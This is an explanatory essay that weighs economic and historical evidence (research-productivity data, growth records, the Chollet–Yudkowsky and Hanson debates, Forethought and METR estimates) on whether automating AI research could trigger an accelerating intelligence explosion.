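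On 10 November Anthropic announced in its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report. METR thinks the threshold could already have been crossed by July, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

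Naam concluded in September that AI was helping researchers but that progress had not sped up, which was reasonable given the public models of that time. METR's results for unreleased models weaken that conclusion for Anthropic, though not yet for the whole industry. As with national growth figures, a steady pace would not have ruled out a contribution from AI.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

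A doubled pace could still be a one-off gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating with the number of researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. They multiply the strengths of three links:

(algorithms from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithms)

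Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links is greater than 1. The first link is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. An algorithm is three times as efficient when it needs a third of the computing to reach the same capability. The third link is estimated at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index. Nobody has a good measurement of the second link, but it would have to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

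The actual increase in uplift is estimated at 9 percent for each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which matches 9 percent compounded over 16 points. At that rate, a model that is one point better would lead to algorithms that add only about 0.56 points to the next model.

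Both numbers are sensitive to their assumptions. The 15 percent depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of that rate. The last column below repeats their calculation for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
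|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

The 9 percent figure is probably too high, though it would be enough under the last estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and that staff time is only part of what research needs. If staff account for a third of research effort, roughly their share of the cost of training models, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 1.6 times. That is 3 percent per point, about a fifth of what the main calculation requires. Naam used his own method and similarly found that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

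The same adjustment makes the staff polls easier to believe. A twelvefold uplift for people who account for a third of the effort would multiply research effort by about 2.3, close to the 1.9 that METR measured.

The feedback is probably getting stronger. If the polls were accurate and the newest internal model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, doubling the staff's productivity would meet the 15 percent requirement before any adjustment for their share of the work. The paper's second method is less favourable. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI models by 0.15 to 0.3, so the share would have to reach at least half to meet the requirement. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't rise 100-fold again. The second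 method is no more reliable than the first, because its factor comes from combining two older studies of different tasks.

Two of the paper's economists, writing as METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the second link the most uncertain and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has sped up, but they find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

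Even feedback that passes the test may not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same, reducing the cost of one to zero halves the total, and progress then stalls. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the high ones to people.

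METR has tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500, but considers that figure very uncertain. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder, and started them from the 78th record, when most of the easy improvements had presumably been made. The models made only small contributions. The experiment measured agents working alone, so it provides little evidence about how much they speed up human researchers.

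## Did the gains add up in the growth record?

American income per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, according to Jones. In that time the United States opened experiment stations and company laboratories, adopted Fisher's statistical methods and built a large system of research grants, and none of these raised growth permanently. Output per hour did grow about a percentage point faster between 1920 and 1970 than before, then slowed again. A series of level effects would produce this rise and fall in growth, but so would electrification, and company research probably explains only about a quarter of it.

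Over the same period the country put far more into research. Either better methods did not raise research productivity much, or something else was lowering it.

### A 41-fold fall in research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. They measure growth as the average TFP growth of each decade. To measure effort, they start with investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. For example, $10 million counts as 200 researchers when graduates earn $50,000.

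They divide by wages because a richer country pays its scientists more. Adjusting only for prices would make effort seem to rise even if the same number of people kept doing the same research.

From the 1930s to 2000–14, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate. Research productivity, the ratio of TFP growth to research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Nearly all of this fall comes from the rise in effort, so errors in measuring TFP would change the result little. If research productivity had stayed constant, annual growth would have risen from 1.5 percent in the 1930s to about 35 percent.

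Errors in the figures for early research effort could matter more. In the 1930s many people still invented in workshops and on farms that reported no research spending, so the starting figure is probably too low. But the whole fall could be explained only if true effort was 41 times the recorded figure, and a sixfold undercount would still leave a fall of nearly sevenfold.

Other ways of counting research effort give similar results. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), the number of full-time American researchers rises about as fast as the main measure. Americans also use ideas from abroad, and the number of researchers in the richer countries of the OECD has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.

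The value of 3.1 for 1−φ in the earlier worked examples comes from these data. In the idea production function, if φ is constant and methods do not improve, research productivity falls by 1−φ percent for each 1 percent rise in technology. Dividing the 5.1 percent fall by technology growth of about 1.65 percent a year gives 3.1, the figure in the published article. The 2017 draft had 3.4, and two other wage adjustments give 2.5 and 2.6. The exact value is uncertain, but all the estimates are well above 1.

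### Chips, crops and medicine

Economy-wide figures for research productivity can mislead if a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, as in the models by Young, Peretto and Howitt. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured it separately for several technologies. The ranges below come from different ways of counting research effort.

| Measure of progress | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Implied 1−φ |
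|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −6.2 to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −4.4 to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −3.3 to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | +1.3 to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not applicable |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6 to −5.7% | not applicable |
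| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7 to −7.2% | not applicable |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and weighted the budgets of conglomerates such as IBM by the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Stricter and looser ways of counting put the increase in researchers per doubling between 8-fold and 26-fold.

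Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, which led the blog Nintil to ask whether ideas had become harder to find or some companies had become worse at finding them. But Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, when it was three years old. Its research budget then grew mainly because the company grew, so the industry total is a better guide.

Research productivity in chips fell fast, by 7 percent a year, but transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year, so chips have the lowest positive 1−φ in the table. Bloom and colleagues suggest that so many industries wanted better chips that companies kept expanding their research despite its falling productivity. A low 1−φ also makes a better research method far more valuable. Doubling research productivity once would eventually put 32 times as many transistors on a chip, by the same formula that gave 25 percent for the whole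 economy. That increase equals ten years of Moore's law.

For crops, they compared the growth of yields with public and private spending on breeding, with and without research on pests and weeds. Cotton is the one case where research productivity may have risen. For new drugs, they measured effort by drug companies' research spending. New drugs per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the fall to 2014 was fivefold. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, and measured effort by counting scientific articles or clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity for cancer halves every 12 years if effort is measured by trials, but every 116 years if it is measured by articles.

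Companies also needed more and more research to raise their sales, staff and stock-market value by a given percentage. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, found the same in China and Germany. This is weaker evidence than the data on transistors or crop yields, because a company can grow by taking customers from a rival without discovering anything.

### What steady growth can hide

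The measured fall in research productivity is the net result of discoveries becoming harder to make and any improvement in methods. If methods did not improve, 1−φ is 3.1, but if they improved by 2 percent a year, it is 4.3. At that 2 percent rate, better methods would have made researchers more than four times as productive between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the remaining discoveries would have become about 176 times harder to make. Better methods would then have added nearly half a percentage point of growth a year.

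Chips are the clearest case of better methods offsetting rising difficulty. Engineers laid out Intel's first microprocessor, with about 2,300 transistors, largely by hand in 1970–71. Modern chips have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers use software to place and check them. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help from other fields would raise measured research productivity in chips. The 18-fold fall in that productivity therefore already includes the benefits of computers and materials science.

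For the whole economy, a fourfold gain from better methods is harder to believe. The largest gains measured in a single field were about threefold, for spreading Embrapa's scientists across Brazil, and 50 percent, for Yates's three-fertiliser experiment. Multiplied together, they come to 4.5-fold, but neither applies to most research. A smaller gain of perhaps 0.5 to 1 percent a year would fit the field studies better, and it would add about 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points to growth, which is too little to detect in the national figures.

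Some of the effect of better methods may be counted as research effort rather than research productivity. Suppose a laboratory with ten chemists buys an instrument that costs as much each year as ten more chemists. Its research effort, measured by spending, doubles. If its discoveries also double, its measured research productivity stays the same, although each chemist now discovers twice as much. Measured productivity would rise only if discoveries more than doubled.

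Organisations have an even larger effect on effort. The company laboratory and the modern research university gave millions of people a career in research. The American population grew about 1.2 percent a year between the 1930s and the 2000s. If research effort had grown only that fast, it could have sustained growth of about 0.4 percent a year at a 1−φ of 3.1, against 1.4 percent at the actual rate. Laboratories and universities account for only part of the difference, because rising school attendance and government budgets also contributed. But the calculation fits Hanlon's evidence on engineers, where growth in the number of inventors was easier to establish than any gain in each inventor's productivity.

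### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, describes their view that ideas are not getting harder to find if the same number of researchers adds the same absolute amount each year, such as a fixed number of bushels. This standard corresponds to φ = 0 in the idea production function, while Bloom and colleagues' standard corresponds to φ = 1. Bloom and colleagues chose percentages because economists want to know whether steady exponential growth requires ever more research. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

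Measuring absolute rather than proportional gains reverses the result for chips. Transistor counts rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors. For the whole economy, research productivity still falls, but by less. Technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the absolute amount added per unit of effort fell about 12-fold instead of 41-fold. The results for medicine don't change, because the drug and life-saving figures already use absolute gains.

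Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that TFP is a bad measure of innovation. According to Clancy, they also object that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, such as cars, rather than from improvements to old ones, such as faster horses. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict somewhat, because TFP is one of the few measures that could capture new kinds of technology. The medical figures also capture some of them, since antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all save lives. Research productivity fell whether measured by TFP or by the medical figures.

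Science, apart from its products, is harder to judge. Clancy reports that before the 1970s nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. Staša Milojević studied paper titles and found that the variety of phrases in equal-sized samples grew for most of the twentieth century but has fallen since 2005. The Nobel committees may have a longer backlog of deserving work, but if important discoveries were becoming more common, it would be odd for the committees to increasingly reward old ones.

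Clancy mentions companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing importance of citations as possible reasons, other than harder problems, why research productivity may have fallen. In the growth equation, these would make μ, the rate at which methods improve, negative. If research institutions had become 1 percent less effective each year, 1−φ would be only 2.5. The data can't distinguish worsening institutions from harder problems. But research productivity fell in industries and countries with very different institutions, so worsening institutions are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

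The strongest challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and a given percentage increase in research raised patents by at least as large a percentage as before. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and that link stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after allowing for patents declined. On this evidence, inventors are no less productive than before, and some other source of growth has weakened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes a similar view, arguing that ideas are becoming harder to sell.

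If Fort and colleagues are right, better methods may have worked well without their benefits reaching the wider economy. More research would then be a less reliable way to raise growth, a point that EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies to the idea of AI as an army of researchers. Fort and colleagues' case depends on whether a patent represents as much of an idea as it did in 1980. American courts strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, and many companies began to file large numbers of patents to use as bargaining chips against rivals. More patents per research dollar could therefore mean smaller ideas. Transistor counts, crop yields and death rates don't rely on patents, and in most of those cases each percentage gain took much more research effort. These measures suggest that ideas have become harder to find, but the patent evidence gives some reason to doubt that this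 explains all of the fall in the economy-wide figures.

### Growth over ten thousand years

Steady growth in incomes is recent. For most of history, as in Lee's model, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, so economists use population to trace technological progress. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer tested this link between people and ideas on long-run data. He relied heavily on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, shown below.

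| Period | World population at start and end, millions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.04% |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.2% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.5% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,500 | 0.9% |

Kremer also had a test that doesn't rely on early world population totals. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. But these are only four cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

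David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. The growth rate rose by nearly half with each doubling of output. If extended into the future, the model's central path reaches infinite output in about 2047. Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast, since nothing physical can become infinite, and growth since the 1970s has been slower than the model would have predicted.

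Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted similar data with periods of steady growth separated by abrupt accelerations. In his account, hunting, farming and industry each had a roughly constant growth rate, and farming and industry each grew about a hundred times faster than the period before. He cautiously suggested that another jump might follow.

If Roodman is right, the Industrial Revolution continued a very old trend, and experimental science and the engineering profession helped sustain it. If Hanson is right instead, something particular changed around 1800, and a new method of invention is a natural candidate for what changed.

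Smooth acceleration is also hard to reconcile with a 1−φ of 3.1. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in England a 1 percent larger population lowered wages by about 0.7 percent, so a 1 percent improvement in technology could support about 1.4 percent more people at the same wage. If inventors were a constant share of the population, growth would speed up only if 1−φ were below about 1.4. Roodman's result implies a 1−φ of about 0.6. With 3.1, growth would have slowed as the population rose. For growth to have accelerated anyway, either ideas must have been much easier to find in the past, or the share of people who invented must have been rising, or better methods such as writing and printing must have kept raising research productivity. Either of the last two would give methods of invention a large part in the acceleration.

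The apparent acceleration in growth before 1500 may not be real. Estimates of world population range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from about 425 to 540 million for 1500. With the highest figure for AD 1 and the lowest for 1500, population grew 0.004 percent a year between those dates, about a tenth of its earlier pace or less. With the lowest figure for AD 1 and the highest for 1500, it grew about 0.08 percent a year, faster than before. Early output figures add almost no independent evidence, because researchers usually calculate them by assuming near-subsistence incomes and multiplying by population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that such data are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few jumps.

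The acceleration after 1500 is much better established. English wage estimates show no growth before 1600 and a clear speed-up after 1810. That pattern looks more like a change of pace in the last few centuries than the late stage of a smooth curve, though England is one country and may have been following discoveries made elsewhere.

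## Does this record count against an intelligence explosion?

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion seldom write out the argument from history in full, but it has four steps:

1. Scientists and companies have improved their own methods of invention many times since 1600.
2. Every improvement gave a bounded gain, and none set off progress that kept accelerating.
3. AI systems that improve AI research are another improvement of the same kind.
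4. So AI will probably give a bounded gain as well.

The growth record supports the second step, at least for the past 150 years. But the conclusion also depends on whether the earlier methods could have set off an acceleration and whether AI research works like the research those methods improved.

An intelligence explosion here means that once AI systems can do all the research that improves AI, each doubling of their capability takes less time than the last, for many doublings and without any extra computer chips. A laboratory that became ten times as fast and stayed at that speed would not qualify, although it would make a decade of progress every year.

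### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who wrote the Keras programming library, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long argued that self-improving AI could advance very quickly, answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

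Chollet mainly argues that self-improvement is already common. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, and a larger empire can raise a larger army to expand further. Science improves itself through books, computers and the internet. In his view, none of these explodes, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. As science grows, for example, each new researcher has to study longer and ends up in a narrower field.

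In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. But he treated the growing number of papers as a measure of the resources science uses, not of what it discovers. He cited attempts to date past discoveries and rate their importance. In these, important discoveries do not come any faster than they used to, so exponentially growing resources have produced linear progress.

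Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops differ enormously in speed. A nuclear bomb also runs on a feedback loop, in which neutrons release more neutrons, and the existence of slower loops does not make it safe. He added that a claim of linear progress is "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale".

The GDP reply shows that Chollet's wording was wrong, but it does not refute his conclusion. An economy that grows by a steady percentage is not growing linearly, but it is not exploding, and the United States needed a 23-fold rise in research effort to keep its growth from falling further. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has recently progressed linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to find inside a single AI. If he is right, the fall in research productivity is a poor guide to AI. But research productivity fell in industries with very different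 institutions, which is some evidence against his explanation.

They also disagreed about how much thinking limits progress. Chollet wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had the same computers, they would make progress about 50 times as fast. By the earlier formula for speeding up one step of a project, this requires thinking to take up 98 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments only 2 percent. The formula is too strict, though, because faster researchers would choose smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky noted.

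Chollet argued that an AI could not build a better AI on its own, because that takes a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Go, where people had accumulated a vast store of knowledge and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in 2017 after three days of playing against itself. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear. The newsletter post *State of play of AI progress* (2025) notes that the systems that furthest exceeded people trained in environments that consisted only of the task. Experiments in AI research are slower, and researchers often disagree about which result is better.

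Neither man quantified how strongly self-improvement feeds back, so it is hard to judge who was right. Yudkowsky had already proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down a curve for the returns on reinvested thinking, so that past observations could rule out some of the curves.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad argues that people who predict an explosion have not appreciated how fast the growth would have to be. Intelligence that grew 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual should start with a low probability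 and needs strong evidence to overcome it.

Past acceleration is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion is coming, he says, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity by 2026. Instead population growth slowed, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

This is a good reason to distrust any model that predicts infinite values, but few people who use such models believe those predictions. A thousandfold rise in twenty years would also be extraordinary, yet computer chips improved at roughly that rate for decades. So the low starting probability is easier to defend for Bostrom's eighteen months than for a less extreme acceleration.

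Thorstad also argues that AI will meet the same diminishing returns as other research, citing the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. But falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. For chips, 1−φ was about 0.2, so if λ was 1, *r* was about 5. If programs running on those chips could have done all the work of designing and making better ones, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall. Progress did not accelerate, because people did the work and their number grew only about 7 percent a year.

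Another of Thorstad's doubts is harder to answer. Hardware that doubles in power every two years for fifty years becomes about 33 million times as powerful, and he asks in what sense AI became 33 million times as intelligent. An explosion in computing efficiency could therefore produce much smaller gains in what AI systems can do.

### Engelbart's tools for improving tools

Douglas Engelbart is the closest example of someone trying to start such a loop on purpose. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to about a thousand computer professionals.

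Hanson, the economist who modelled growth as a sequence of separate modes, discusses Engelbart's team in *Friendly Teams* (2008). In a blog debate with Yudkowsky, he had imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools would improve each other so quickly that it took over the world. Engelbart's team was the nearest real equivalent, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of tool builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

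Yudkowsky answered that the mouse made people more productive at most tasks but hardly any better at inventing the next improvement. In the terms used earlier, Engelbart raised θ a little, but that increase did not lead to another.

One team with 1960s computers is weak evidence, and its sponsors may have run out of patience. Hanson's point about small insights is more useful. It counts against a lone team or a single AI suddenly leaving everyone else behind, but it counts less against an intelligence explosion driven by an industry with millions of users and hundreds of thousands of AI copies, which could accumulate small insights very quickly.

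### Why earlier gains stayed bounded

Most of the measured gains from earlier methods were small, such as the 50 percent from Yates's three-fertiliser design or the 10 percent from ranking NIH grants, and harder problems then hid part of the benefit. The historical argument against an intelligence explosion would be stronger if these methods had made research much more productive and growth had still not accelerated.

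The methods were also rare. The seven candidates listed at the start of this history came about sixty years apart on average. If each had made all research 50 percent more productive, the average gain would have been about 0.7 percent a year, which is too little to see in national growth figures. An improvement of that size every sixty years is weak evidence of what a large improvement every few months would do.

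Past methods also spread slowly, as hybrid corn did. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its "generation time". Earlier methods had generation times of decades. An AI company needs months to train a new model, and a program can revise the instructions and tools around an existing model in seconds, though the gains from such revisions probably run out quickly.

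The dates still give Chollet's argument some support. If each method had strongly helped to produce the next, the gaps between them should have shrunk, but they did not clearly shrink between 1660 and 2000. The list is too short and too selective to prove much.

### Researchers that a company can copy

No earlier method could produce researchers, so even a field with a high *r*, such as chips, had no way to explode.

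AI could supply that missing link. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could probably use the same computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. More efficient software would allow more copies on the same chips. Each copy also starts with the original's training, so AI systems avoid the long education that Chollet counts among the limits on human science.

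The first AI systems able to replace researchers may be much less efficient than the people they replace. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. That number would rise as the software improved, so this inefficiency affects when the feedback loop starts more than whether it accelerates.

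Before 1900, when better farming did raise the number of people who could have ideas, population growth seems to have sped up. Hanlon draws a related lesson from the rise of engineers in an essay that opens with AI. Standard growth theories treat the way people develop technology as fixed, and his does not. He offers this as perspective and makes no forecast. His example suggests that new methods can raise growth, but British growth rose by only a few tenths of a percentage point over several generations, which looks nothing like an explosion.

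### Estimates for AI software

In AI software, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. Forethought collected estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, and Tom Davidson had earlier made a similar estimate for hardware. The last row of this table converts the estimate of 1−φ for the American economy into the same units.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
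| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |
| American economy | 0.3 |

The image-recognition figure is probably the most relevant to today's AI, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software efficiency does, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last when *r* is 0.8, and a third less time when *r* is 2.4. Epoch's preliminary analysis suggested that *r* is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

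Forethought then made two adjustments that raised the estimates of *r* to a best guess of about 1 to 4. Better ways of using a finished model add to gains in training, and new abilities add to gains in efficiency. Forethought judged that each could increase *r* by up to a factor of two, but nobody has measured either effect.

The estimates have several weaknesses. Those for image recognition and reinforcement learning cover only about ten and four years respectively, and both concern tasks much narrower than AI research. They are based on the number of researchers, with no adjustment for ability. Epoch also measured how much compute it took to train a system, while the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run each one.

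The most serious problem is that computing power was growing at the same time. Image-recognition efficiency doubled about every 9 months, so an *r* of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled about every 13 months. If computing power for experiments made up half of the research input and doubled every 6 months, total research input doubled about every 8 months, and *r* was only 0.9. With the number of chips fixed, *r* would stay at 0.9 if better software proportionally reduced the computing power each experiment needed. If it didn't, only the half of the input that comes from thinking would grow, and *r* would fall to 0.45.

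Forethought makes a similar allowance and lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2. Suppose efficiency takes a month to double for the first time after full automation. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency grows by the same amount every month and is 13 times its starting level after a year. This is the linear progress that Chollet predicts. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about three and a half months, so some other limit would have to stop the growth. Even an *r* of 0.7, which is too low for an explosion, gives a roughly 30-fold improvement in just under a year.

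### Computing power and training time

The case for a computing bottleneck is that AI research is mostly experimental. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same chips as before could not test most of their ideas. Past researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing because nobody had been able to experiment at that scale before. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips would run out of easy improvements.

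Forethought accepts that this could slow progress but lists ways around it. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power. Researchers can learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. How much computing power these methods would save is unknown, and it largely determines which end of the 0.5 to 2 range is right.

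*State of play of AI progress* puts more weight on data and judgement than on chips. It argues that researchers explore the data, launch large training runs on intuition and find some improvements by luck, so their work is not mainly well-defined coding problems. For example, a small set of training examples about following instructions unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics. The post predicted that for a few years AI would help researchers without any obvious acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 counts against that forecast, though less clearly for the industry as a whole. It does not refute the argument about intuition, because people still choose the research directions.

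Training time is a separate limit, because the most capable models take months to train and can't help with research until training ends. Companies could use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective computing power.

Forethought's 2026 paper shows that if every trip round the loop takes some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite however much each trip adds. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so capability becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, capability never becomes infinite, but after almost four years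 it doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. Sceptics who show that growth can't be infinite have therefore not shown that it will be slow.

### How far the odds should move

The hypothesis is that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of AI research. The historical record should multiply the odds on this hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the record would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The ratios below are rough, and they differ because people read the same history differently.

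| Reading of the record | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods could have set off an explosion and did not | 0.2 | 17% | 5% |
| Harder problems cancelled the gains, and AI research will be similar | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Earlier methods could not explode because they did not produce researchers | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Growth accelerated while technology fed more people | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |

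The 0.2 comes from supposing that, in a world where explosions are possible, each of the seven methods had a one in five chance of starting one. The chance that none did is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 0.21. This calculation favours the sceptics because it treats the methods as independent, although several arrived together and influenced each other. With three independent cases instead of seven, the ratio is 0.51, and a 50 percent belief falls only to 34 percent.

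The 0.5 for harder problems is a judgement. Crops and the whole economy had an *r* far below 1, which is some reason to expect a low *r* in AI research. But chips and most kinds of software, which resemble AI research more closely, had a higher *r*. The 1.5 for population growth is also a judgement, and the data before 1500 are too poor to justify a larger figure.

The reading with a ratio of 1 has the most support. No method since 1600 supplied its own researchers, so both sides should have expected no explosion. The reading about harder problems also has some force, because nothing exempts AI research from diminishing returns. Somebody who gave each of these readings a 40 percent chance, and the reading that most favours the sceptics 20 percent, would use an overall ratio of 0.64. That would lower a 50 percent belief in an intelligence explosion to 39 percent, and a 20 percent belief to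 14 percent.

A direct test would move the odds much further. An AI company could hold its computing power fixed, let AI systems do the research and time successive doublings of efficiency. If *r* were 2, the second doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the first, and if *r* were 0.5, it would take twice as long. But according to Forethought's 2026 paper, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later.
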